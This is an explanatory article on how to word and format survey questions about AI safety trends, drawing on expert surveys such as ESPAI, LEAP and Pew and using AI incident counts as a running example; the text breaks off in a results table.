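# Designing survey questions about expected AI safety trends: directional, no-estimate and numeric answers

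## The kinds of answer a forecast question can allow, and the AI surveys that use them

Surveys of AI researchers and other experts include questions about where the technology is heading. Some of these concern safety, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how much money cybercrime will cost, or when a government will restrict a model. A trend question asks how a stated quantity will change between a baseline and a later date. The results depend on who answers and on what kind of answer the questionnaire allows. Two people with the same view of the future can produce very different data if one ticks a box and the other types a percentage.

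### One expectation, six answers

Suppose a public database lists 400 AI incidents for 2026, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A researcher thinks the yearly number will rise by 2028. Depending on the questionnaire, she might give any of the following answers.

| Kind of answer | What she enters | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Directional answer | "Higher", from a choice of higher, about the same and lower | Which way the count will move, with no size or likelihood |
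| No-estimate answer | "No estimate" | That she declines to forecast |
| Probability | An 85 percent chance that the 2028 count exceeds 400 | How likely she thinks one stated outcome is |
| Date | 2031, as the year by which the yearly count has an even chance of having reached 800 | When she expects a threshold to fall |
| Point estimate | 520 incidents in 2028 | Her single best guess, with no sign of how firm it is |
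| Quantiles | A 10 percent chance of fewer than 380 incidents in 2028, 50 percent of fewer than 520, 90 percent of fewer than 800 | Her best guess and the room for error around it |

A quantile is a value that the respondent thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. The table includes a "no estimate" answer because the researcher may think her expectation is too weak to put on record. Choosing "no estimate" differs from leaving the question blank, because a blank could mean that she was tired, missed the question or disliked it.

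Her three quantiles imply several of the other answers. The middle value, 520, serves as a best guess. It is above 400, so the direction is up. Because 400 is a little more than her 10 percent value, she must put the chance of a rise somewhat below 90 percent. But her quantiles can't be recovered from those answers, since "higher", for example, fits both 450 incidents and 4,000.

### The two main survey series

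Much of the evidence on how AI experts answer such questions comes from two series. The research project AI Impacts ran the older one, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its respondents are researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they invited researchers who had published at the conferences NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 took part. In 2023 they added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and 2,778 took part.

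The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at the six venues. AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents of the year before.

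The survey invitation is deliberately vague, which matters when interpreting the results. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients would not have known to expect questions about extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. AI Impacts assigns most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of the sample, so a result from the 2023 round may rest on several hundred answers rather than all 2,778.

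ESPAI uses most of the answer types in the table. For milestones such as "AI can do this task", half of the respondents see a year and give the probability that AI will reach the milestone by then (fixed-years questions). The other half see a probability and give the year (fixed-probabilities questions). Fixed-years questions produce later dates. Other questions ask for a single percentage or a choice among bands such as "even chance (41-60%)". The survey also has a three-way direction question about past progress. In 2023, 60 percent of respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17 percent said the first half.

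The other series is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. ESPAI draws up a new list of authors for each round, whereas LEAP returns to a standing panel. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who proved unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Although the surveys are described as monthly, there was a wave about every six weeks between the second, which opened on 18 August 2025, and the eighth, which opened on 20 April 2026 and is covered in the institute's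 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

LEAP asks mostly for numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* lists the subjects of the ninth wave, the one most closely related to AI safety. Panelists gave the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, the financial loss they expect from cybercrime, and the date by which they expect a major government to restrict the release of an AI model.

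### Probability, median, mean and distribution

A probability expresses how likely someone thinks an outcome is, from 0 percent (impossible) to 100 percent (certain). A good forecaster expects about three of every twenty forecasts made at 85 percent to fail, so one year with few incidents would not refute the forecast by the researcher in the table.

Survey researchers usually summarize many people's answers with a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If five people put the chance of some disaster at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 15.6 percent, and the 60 percent answer accounts for most of the gap. If that answer were 20 percent instead, the mean would drop to 7.6 percent and the median would still be 5 percent.

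In 2023, ESPAI asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version of the question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. IFLScience mistakenly reported the 5 percent as the mean. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* correctly reported that half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more, though it objected to the way the question frames the subject.

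When a survey asks for the probability of each of several outcomes, the median answers need not add up to 100 percent, because each median can come from a different respondent. The first ESPAI round asked how likely the long-run effect of human-level AI was to be extremely good, good, neutral, bad or extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent, which add up to 80 percent.

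A distribution is the full spread of values that a median or mean summarizes. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent on the same extinction question. Across three versions of the question, it reports that 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. These shares describe a distribution across people, which reflects how far they disagree. The researcher's quantiles for 2028 describe a distribution of one person's beliefs, and its width reflects how unsure she is. People can be very unsure without disagreeing, since a hundred respondents could all have wide distributions and give the same three numbers. For the arrival of full automation, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range, from a 20 percent chance by 2048 to an 80 percent chance by 2103,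 rather than the median year alone.

Some percentages in survey reports are shares of respondents, not probabilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 percent of US adults and 91 percent of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If every US adult thought this was 40 percent likely, the share who said they expected it could well be near zero.

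### Forecasts, preferences and levels of concern

A forecast is about what will happen, a preference is about what someone wants, and a level of concern is about how much something troubles them. They can be hard to tell apart on a questionnaire because all three can use the same answer scale. For example, "Will AI progress be slower in two years?" and "Should AI progress be slower?" can both have the answer options "slower", "about the same" and "faster".

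*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" The answer options ranged from "much less" through "about the same" to "much more", and 68 percent of respondents wanted more. These options are directional, but the question was about what researchers wanted, so it doesn't show whether they expected safety to receive more attention. Some may have wanted safety to be prioritized more because they expected it to receive less attention.

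ESPAI asks about all three kinds, forecasts, preferences and concern, and Portfolio presents the 2024 results together. The median forecast was a 10 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. AI Impacts also asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. Asked about concern, 83 percent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

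These answers do not follow from one another. About half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10 percent or more, yet only about a third favoured a slower pace. Even if everyone in that third also belonged to the half, about 17 in every 100 respondents gave a chance of 10 percent or more and did not pick "slower". They may doubt that slowing down would help, or expect large benefits from speed. Ratings of concern are even harder to interpret, since a person may choose "substantial" because a harm is likely or because it would be terrible.

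Press reports often fail to distinguish between forecasts, preferences and fears. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) leads with a preference, reporting that more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) rests on a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, in which 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The essay then presents it as puzzling that people who hold this belief still use chatbots as before. Part of the puzzle comes from the essay's headline, which refers to fear although the poll question measured perceived likelihood.

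NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* says surveys suggest "growing concern", and cites an expert estimate of a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years, a poll in which more than half of Americans were concerned, and another in which 83 percent favored regulating or slowing AI. Only the second figure measures concern, and none of them can show that concern is growing, which would require asking the same question at two dates. Small surveys add to the confusion when they mix different kinds of question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on 103 researchers whom the outlet Cybernews questioned in October 2026. The survey found that 24.3 percent expected human-level AI within two years and 30.4 percent found it "very plausible" that a self-improving system would pose a major risk within five years, but the headline result was that nearly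 40 percent wanted a slowdown. "Very plausible" is also hard to interpret, because nobody can tell whether it means 20 percent or 80 percent.

Articles can report such surveys properly without much extra space. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the ESPAI lead, describes the forecasts for 39 tasks in one sentence and the ratings of concern about 11 scenarios in the next.

### Easy answers and precise answers

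The designer of a forecast question has to balance ease of answering against the information gained. Almost anyone can give a direction in a few seconds, but it provides little information. Quantiles provide much more if the respondent knows the subject. However, someone who has never thought about incident counts can still enter 380, 520 and 800, and nothing in the data file will distinguish those numbers from an expert's.

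ESPAI offers some evidence that this happens. According to AI Impacts, on average 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, so few people declined to give a number. The survey also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the topic had at most come up in conversation a few times, gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. AI Impacts makes a good argument from this that worried specialists do not drive the headline result. But it also means that readers can't tell from the median how much thought went into the answers.

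Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill, and that the predictions should not be taken as "a reliable guide to objective truth". The AI Impacts FAQ calls them rough estimates but defends collecting them on the grounds that every AI policy already relies on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than an unacknowledged guess by whoever is in charge. In a review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly advise planners to build scenarios from forecasts and not to treat the forecasts as "point estimates to optimize around".

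Numeric answers are more informative than directional ones and no less honest. If 90 out of 100 people say that incidents will be higher, a regulator still cannot tell whether to plan for 450 reports a year or 4,000. A rough number would help even if it were off by a third. It also commits the respondent to a more specific claim. Someone who puts a risk at 10 percent denies both that it is negligible and that it is likely, while someone who answers "higher" denies neither.

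Some surveys use a format in between. The organisers of a public event at Harvard reused ESPAI's extinction question but offered percentage bands instead of asking for an exact number, so respondents didn't have to give a more precise answer than, for example, 40 to 60 percent. The change makes the results harder to compare with ESPAI's. The audience's median fell in the 40 to 60 percent band, far above ESPAI's 5 percent, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the change of format among the possible reasons, along with a self-selected audience and a gap of more than two years between the surveys.

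Economists, by contrast, ask for more detail. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) describes how the European Central Bank collects quarterly forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment from a panel of professionals, who give both a point forecast and a probability distribution. The distribution shows how uncertain each forecaster is. This format suits people who fill in the same form every quarter and can check their previous answers against official statistics. Few AI researchers have had that kind of practice with incident counts.

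## Defining the trend before choosing the answer format

Most people could answer yes or no to the question "Will AI become safer?", but one might be thinking of self-driving cars in 2027 and another of superintelligent machines in 2050, and nobody could establish which of them was right. Asking for a number instead does not solve this problem, because an answer of "70 percent" would still refer to an undefined event.

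A trend question has a definite answer only if it specifies a quantity, a source for that quantity, a baseline, an end date and a resolution rule, which states the source and procedure for later deciding which answer was right. It may also include a condition, such as "if AI progress is rapid". Small differences in these parts can change the results a lot. ESPAI described full automation in two ways, one about tasks and one about occupations, and the median dates were decades apart.

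### From "Will AI become safer?" to the incident count for 2027

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of reported AI incidents. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the database's total as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite the previous year's AI Index for a 2023 total of 149. The count therefore rose by 56 percent in 2024 and 55 percent in 2025.

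A question writer can get from the vague question to this series one part at a time.

| Part added | Wording | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Will AI become safer? | Almost everything |
| Quantity | Will there be more or fewer AI incidents? | Which events count, and who counts them |
| Source | Will the AI Incident Database list more or fewer incidents? | More or fewer than when |
| Baseline | Will it list more or fewer than the 362 for 2025? | Which year to forecast |
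| End date | Will it list more or fewer for 2027 than the 362 for 2025? | Which version of the 2027 total decides |

With a resolution rule, the question becomes: "The 2026 AI Index gives 362 recorded incidents for 2025. Compared with 362, what number will the 2028 AI Index give for 2027? If that edition gives no number, we will use the database's own total for 2027 as of 30 June 2028." This wording works with a directional answer, a point estimate or quantiles.

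A question that doesn't specify the quantity is ambiguous even for readers of a single report. Stanford HAI also presents a survey of business leaders, run with the consultancy McKinsey, in which the share of organizations reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Among organizations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent. The answer to "Are incidents in companies becoming more common?" is "about the same" if the quantity is the share of companies affected, but probably "yes" if it is the number of incidents at each affected company.

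If a question doesn't name a data source, respondents may start from very different numbers. The OECD runs an automated monitor that collects AI incidents from news in many languages. Its six-month average was 326 incidents a month in early 2026, which would come to about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. A respondent who knew only the OECD series could forecast 3,000 incidents for 2027 and mean a decrease.

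"Compared with today" is a poor baseline, because in late 2026 there is no total for 2026 yet. The baseline also has to make clear whether the question is about the level of the count or its growth. If the count kept growing by 55 percent a year, it would reach roughly 870 in 2027. A respondent who expects 500 thinks the count will be higher but its growth will slow sharply, so she could reasonably answer yes or no to "Will the trend in incidents continue?"

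The end date includes both the year to forecast and the day on which someone looks up the result. The AI Incident Database adds entries slowly because human editors review every submission, and Stanford HAI warns that totals for past years keep changing. Comparing the 2027 number published in 2028 with the 2025 number published in 2026 gives late entries about the same time to arrive for each year. If the rule used the latest total for both years, 2025 would have had two extra years to collect entries, which would bias the result towards "lower".

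A question's resolution rule can matter within days of a survey closing, as it did in LEAP's ninth wave. Panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave this a 50 percent chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. If the question had only said "restrict a model", people could now dispute whether the suspension resolved it.

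Sources can also change after the survey. Another LEAP question was about the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test whose problems change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. LEAP will resolve the question at 33 percent or more, even if models do worse on later problem sets. When no statistic is published, some question writers appoint people to decide the answer. *Long list of AI questions* relies on a "resolution council" for a best estimate of worldwide spending on training AI. This allows questions about almost anything, but respondents then have to forecast the council's judgment as well as what actually happens.

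A question can have all its parts and still miss its purpose. The guide *Best practices for question writing* warns of outcomes that fit the wording but not the intention, such as a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat when the question was about deaths in the disputed South China Sea. It also warns of "trivial pathways", where the answer depends on something uninteresting. The incident question has such a pathway, because the count could change a great deal with no change in AI if the AI Incident Database hired more editors or lost its funding. A designer can add the condition "if the database keeps its present review process", or at least ask respondents what they assumed.

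The same guide recommends choosing thresholds about which people are uncertain. By that standard 362 is a weak choice, because after two rises of more than 50 percent most informed respondents will say "higher". A threshold of 870 would divide them better. But 870 represents a continued trend, and many respondents would find a comparison with that harder to follow than one with a published total.

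### Why a higher count need not mean less safety

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose the count rises by 50 percent from 2025 to 2027, to 543. Incidents per use may have risen by 50 percent, in which case AI has become less safe. But use may have risen by 50 percent while the risk per use stayed the same, or the database may have gone from recording 10 percent of incidents to recording 15 percent, with no change in harm. These factors can also change in opposite directions. If use doubles and incidents per use fall by 30 percent, the count rises by 40 percent, to 507, although each use has become safer.

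Both use and reporting have probably contributed to the recent rise. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, 88 percent of organizations have adopted AI, and generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the growth in records partly to expanding deployment, which brings more cases into public or semi-public records. These figures don't show how much each factor contributed to the rise from 233 to 362.

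Williams and Scurrell call the counts severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. They are probably right about the level, but underreporting does not necessarily distort the direction. If the database misses nine in ten incidents every year, its count still rises and falls with the true number. The direction becomes unreliable when the share of incidents recorded changes, for instance because journalists become more interested in AI. The database also covers English-language media and highly visible cases more heavily, so its count could stay flat while harm grew elsewhere.

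A rate per use would remove one of the three factors, but it needs a reliable measure of use. Adoption figures are a bad substitute because they count an organization once whether it tries a chatbot every week or runs thousands of AI agents. An adoption share of 88 percent can also rise by only 12 points, even if use multiplies. Rates can also hide growing harm. If incidents per use halve and use quadruples, the number of incidents doubles. The rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a product, and the count to a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire.

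Expert ratings, such as scores for a risk's severity on a five-point scale, can include harms that never reach a database. They can also cover catastrophes that have not happened, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts judged 24 risks. The disadvantage is that each expert decides what to include. One panelist in a study of AI risks, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, called a question about harm "severely flawed" because substantial harm had already happened and would continue even if AI were beneficial on net. Another expert who subtracted the benefits could agree with him about every fact and give a much lower rating. A change in the average rating from one year to the next may also reflect recent news or a different group of experts.

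The count is the best of these options for the running example, because an established report publishes it every year and anyone can check the answer. Both the question and the write-up should say "recorded incidents". If 70 percent of respondents choose "higher", they expect more recorded incidents, but the designer would need another question to find out whether they expect AI to be less safe.

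### Forecasts under stated conditions

Many forecasts about AI safety depend on how fast the technology advances. In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists therefore made forecasts under different scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Panelists estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. The unconditional medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

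| AI-caused catastrophe, median expert | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarizes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That figure is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve, although both probabilities are small. Panelists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67 percent of that risk to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30 percent in the slow one.

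An unconditional forecast combines a belief about how likely rapid progress is with a belief about how dangerous it would be. Two experts might both put the risk by 2050 at 2 percent for different reasons. One thinks rapid progress has a 50 percent chance, and that the risk is 3 percent if it happens and 1 percent if it doesn't. The other thinks rapid progress has only a 10 percent chance, but that the risk is 11 percent if it happens and 1 percent if it doesn't. Their unconditional forecasts are identical, but if rapid progress arrived, the first expert's estimate would rise to 3 percent and the second's to 11. They would probably favour very different policies long before that.

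Readers can't reliably work out from the table how likely experts think rapid progress is. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, the row for 2050 would imply 25 percent and the row for 2100 about 38 percent, even though both rows refer to the same event, rapid progress by 2030. The results differ because there are futures between slow and rapid and because the medians in a row can come from different people. A designer who wants this breakdown should ask each respondent how likely each scenario is, and then do the calculation person by person.

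The conditional forecasts also don't show what speeding up AI would cause. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Conditional Trees* that the links between events in their own conditional forecasts can be causal but don't have to be. A world with rapid progress by 2030 might also have more investment, more rivalry between governments and weaker regulation. An expert who expects these to occur together will include their effects in her answer. This may be why the institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk.

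The question about cybercrime has all the parts of a good trend question. The quantity is the financial loss reported to the FBI, and the baseline is nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. A directional answer would have hidden this difference, since most experts would presumably have ticked "higher" in both cases. Conditions are therefore most useful with numeric answers, unless they are strong enough to reverse the direction. The FBI figure has the same weakness as the incident count, because it can rise when more victims report their losses.

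A question can also be conditional on the event itself. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Assuming that such an event happens, experts gave even odds that it comes by 2035. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of such an event by 2035 at about 31 percent (half of 62), though a careless reader could report it as 50 percent.

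In a conditional question, the condition needs as careful a definition as the outcome. In 2030, people could still disagree about whether "AI that matches the best humans" exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated dashboard, where AI models make the forecasts, instead uses the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures how capable models are. The models' median forecast for that score in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. A score is easy to check, but human respondents learn much less from it about what the world would be like than they would from a described scenario. With either kind of condition, if progress is rapid, nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assumed slow progress.

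### The case for loose wording

Two sets of online polls in 2026 left out most of these parts. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) invited readers of a discussion forum to spend two minutes agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". Alignment here means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a model. Tidmarsh explained in the comments that "robust alignment" was deliberately vague, so that it would incorporate each respondent's own view of how hard alignment is. Brazilek added that "disagree" covered both people who think later training is enough and people who think the field needs entirely new methods, so the data cannot separate these nearly opposite views.

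The word "will" caused a different problem. One statement was that a world with many competing powers "will" lose more than 90 percent of its value, and a respondent objected that "will" is not "could". Tidmarsh replied that people have very different ideas of what "could" means, and that full agreement was supposed to mean "definitely true". Another respondent, Dawn Drescher, had to express severity and probability on one scale. She wrote that even the strongest agreement understated how bad she thought the outcome might be, while "will" overstated how likely she thought it was.

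For the next round, CaML, the group behind the polls, added definitions in footnotes, told respondents to read forecasts as covering roughly the next two years, and explained that percentage agreement meant credence. Vasco Grilo still could not answer, writing that the terms would need far more detail before he could give a probabilistic forecast. For the claim that benchmarks will become useless, he asked whether this meant 90, 99 or 99.9 percent of them, and how useless they had to be. Depending on the definitions, his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement. He suggested making the questions clear enough to publish on the forecasting site Metaculus, but accepted that fewer people would then take part. The organiser who replied agreed that clarity and accessibility could conflict.

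Grilo's standard is right for anyone who wants to publish the percentages as probabilities, but meeting it can take a lot of detail. *Conditional Trees* includes a question about AI systems taking over administrative power. To make it resolvable, McCaslin and colleagues had to list separate thresholds for frozen assets, blocked voters, restricted movement, limited internet access, and lost access to housing or jobs. Few people would read all that in a two-minute poll. The question writers therefore considered both the mental load on forecasters and how much of the original idea each wording captured.

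A stronger argument for loose wording is that precise indicators can miss most of what matters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance, in which questions that resolve cleanly and soon are often only loosely connected to the long-run danger. *Forecasters*, an essay on the limits of forecasting, similarly argues that questions that are too broad depend on the whims of whoever resolves them, while those that are too narrow miss what people care about.

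To measure this gap, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people about what would change their minds on AI extinction risk, wrote 75 resolvable questions from the interviews, and had eight skilled forecasters estimate how much each answer would shift their views. The best question would remove about 6 percent of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction by 2100, compared with 0.3 percent for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites. Eight people is a very small sample, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar result: one of the best questions resolving by 2030 was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters. If carefully chosen indicators are this uninformative about AI risk, a yearly incident count will be even less informative.

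Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes both kinds of question, and clusters of indicators that each relate to the long-run outcome but overlap little with one another. A small survey could do something similar by following the incident question with "Overall, do you expect AI to do more harm, about as much harm or less harm in 2027 than in 2025?" and a box for respondents to say what they had in mind. A commenter on the CaML polls, who had changed an answer after learning what a question meant, thought written explanations would help show how people had read the wording. Someone who expects a higher incident count but less harm probably expects better reporting, and their explanation can confirm this.

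## Writing a higher, same or lower question and reading its results

Once a trend question has a quantity, a source, a baseline and an end date, the designer can write the answer options. For the question that compares the 2027 incident count with the 362 for 2025, they might be:

- higher (399 or more)
- about the same (326 to 398)
- lower (325 or fewer)
- no estimate

The figures in brackets show the same-band, the range of change around zero that counts as "about the same". Here it is 10 percent either side of 362. Most of the surveys described below don't include one, so their results are harder to interpret than they look.

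### Wording the options and setting the same-band

"About the same" works better than "the same", because hardly anyone expects exactly 362 incidents again. "Higher" and "lower" are also preferable to "worse" and "better", because a higher count may simply reflect better reporting.

The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, uses the same three options in its World Economic Survey. According to *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method* (Henzel and Wollmershäuser, 2005), the survey reached about 1,100 experts in 90 countries four times a year. One question asked whether inflation would be "higher", "about the same" or "lower" in six months. The form didn't define how large a change counted as "higher" or "lower".

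If the question doesn't define "about the same", two people with the same forecast can answer differently. Suppose two researchers both expect 390 incidents for 2027, a rise of almost 8 percent. One thinks that anything below 10 percent is noise and ticks "about the same". The other sees 28 more incidents and ticks "higher". Someone reading the results would think they disagree about the future, when they only disagree about what "about the same" means.

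In July 2004 the ifo Institute asked its experts for the current inflation rate, the rate above which they would answer "higher" and the rate below which they would answer "lower". At an inflation rate of 2 percent, the fitted upper threshold was about 2.6 percent and the lower one 1.5 percent. At 10 percent, they were about 11.8 and 8.4 percent. The range they would call "the same" was therefore wider when inflation was higher, though it grew less than proportionally. The inflation rate explained only 32 to 39 percent of the variation in the thresholds, so experts looking at the same rate often had quite different ranges.

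In about 60 percent of the usable answers, the two thresholds were equally far from the current rate. In 26 percent, the threshold for "higher" was farther away than the one for "lower", and in 14 percent it was closer. Many experts found the question difficult. Of the 437 who replied, 35 put both thresholds on the same side of the current rate and 37 entered the same number three times. Only 285 gave complete answers that Henzel and Wollmershäuser could use. It is easier to tell respondents the band than to ask them for theirs.

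The band should be wider than the ordinary errors in the count. A 2 percent band would allow only seven incidents either way, and clearing a backlog could add that many to the AI Incident Database. But a band that is too wide would hide changes that matter. A 50 percent band would run from 181 to 543, and a regulator who has to hire investigators would not regard 362 and 540 as about the same. Ten percent is a reasonable compromise for this question. Printing the limits as counts saves respondents from working out the percentages.

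### Three categories or five, and in what order

With five answer categories instead of three, a question can separate a small rise from a large one. For example, ESPAI's question about the best pace for AI development offers "much slower" as well as slower. Portfolio reports that the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 percent, a change that a three-way question would have hidden.

Extra categories need stated limits, since "much higher" is even vaguer than "higher". They should also cover both directions equally. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) includes a question about how an organization's spending on AI security controls will change over the next 12 months. The options are three sizes of increase (more than 25 percent, 10 to 25 percent and less than 10 percent), "stay the same" and a single "decrease". This list suggests that an increase is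 the normal answer. A planned increase of 1 percent also fits both the smallest increase and, to most people, "stay the same".

A balanced version for the incident count could add "much higher (544 or more)" and "much lower (180 or fewer)". After the recent growth, many respondents might choose "much higher", so starting that option at 724, twice the baseline, would probably divide them better between "higher" and "much higher". The options would then no longer be symmetrical around the baseline, but this seems acceptable when the counts are printed beside each option.

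More categories also help with the analysis. Three shares that add up to 100 percent contain only two independent numbers. Those are just enough to estimate an average and a spread if the same-band is known, leaving none to check the estimate. Japan's consumer confidence survey has used seven categories for expected price changes since April 2004, some with stated limits. According to *Measuring Inflation Expectations Using Interval‐Coded Data*, this allows researchers to estimate up to six quantities each month, including the same-band.

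A survey can also ask for the direction first and the size afterwards. *Householders' Inflation Expectations* (1999) describes an Australian survey that asks whether prices will go up or down and then "by how much". About 15 to 20 percent of respondents give no figure. The Melbourne Institute, which runs the survey, assigns them figures with the same distribution as the figures given by people who chose the same direction. This keeps their answers in the results, but it assumes that people who can't name a figure expect the same changes as people who can.

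The order of the options can also affect the answers, because some people pick the first one that seems acceptable. The usual remedy is to show half of the respondents "higher" first and the other half "lower" first. If the options have numerical limits, reversing the whole list is best because it keeps the ranges in sequence. Each respondent should see the same order throughout the questionnaire, and "no estimate" should come last, separate from the forecasts.

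### Pew's questions about jobs

Surveys of AI safety researchers do not seem to have offered higher, same and lower options together with a no-estimate answer. The ESPAI pace question is about preferences. CybSafe's *2026-2027 security awareness predictions* (2026) is closer in subject. It reports a survey of people who work in cybersecurity, in which 47.2 percent believed that AI would increase human cyber risk and 13.6 percent believed that AI would reduce it. The other 39.2 percent gave some other answer, and it matters a great deal whether they expected no change or had no idea.

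The best-documented example with all four answers is about employment. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys in which the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, put the same questions to the public and to AI experts. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 and weighted the sample to match the adult population. Between 14 August and 31 October 2024, it surveyed 1,013 experts living in the US who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Pew didn't weight the experts' answers, because nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of the whole population of AI experts.

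Pew asked respondents to think about the US over the next 20 years. The question was "do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to", and the answer options were "more jobs", "fewer jobs", "will not make much difference" and "not sure". Pew then asked about ten occupations and showed each respondent five of them. It alternated whether "more" or "fewer" came first and always put the other two options last, in the same order. The table gives the results in percent. At most 1 percent of either group left any of these questions blank.

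| Jobs | Public: more | Fewer | Little difference | Not sure | Experts: more | Fewer | Little difference | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 5 | 64 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 39 | 33 | 10 |
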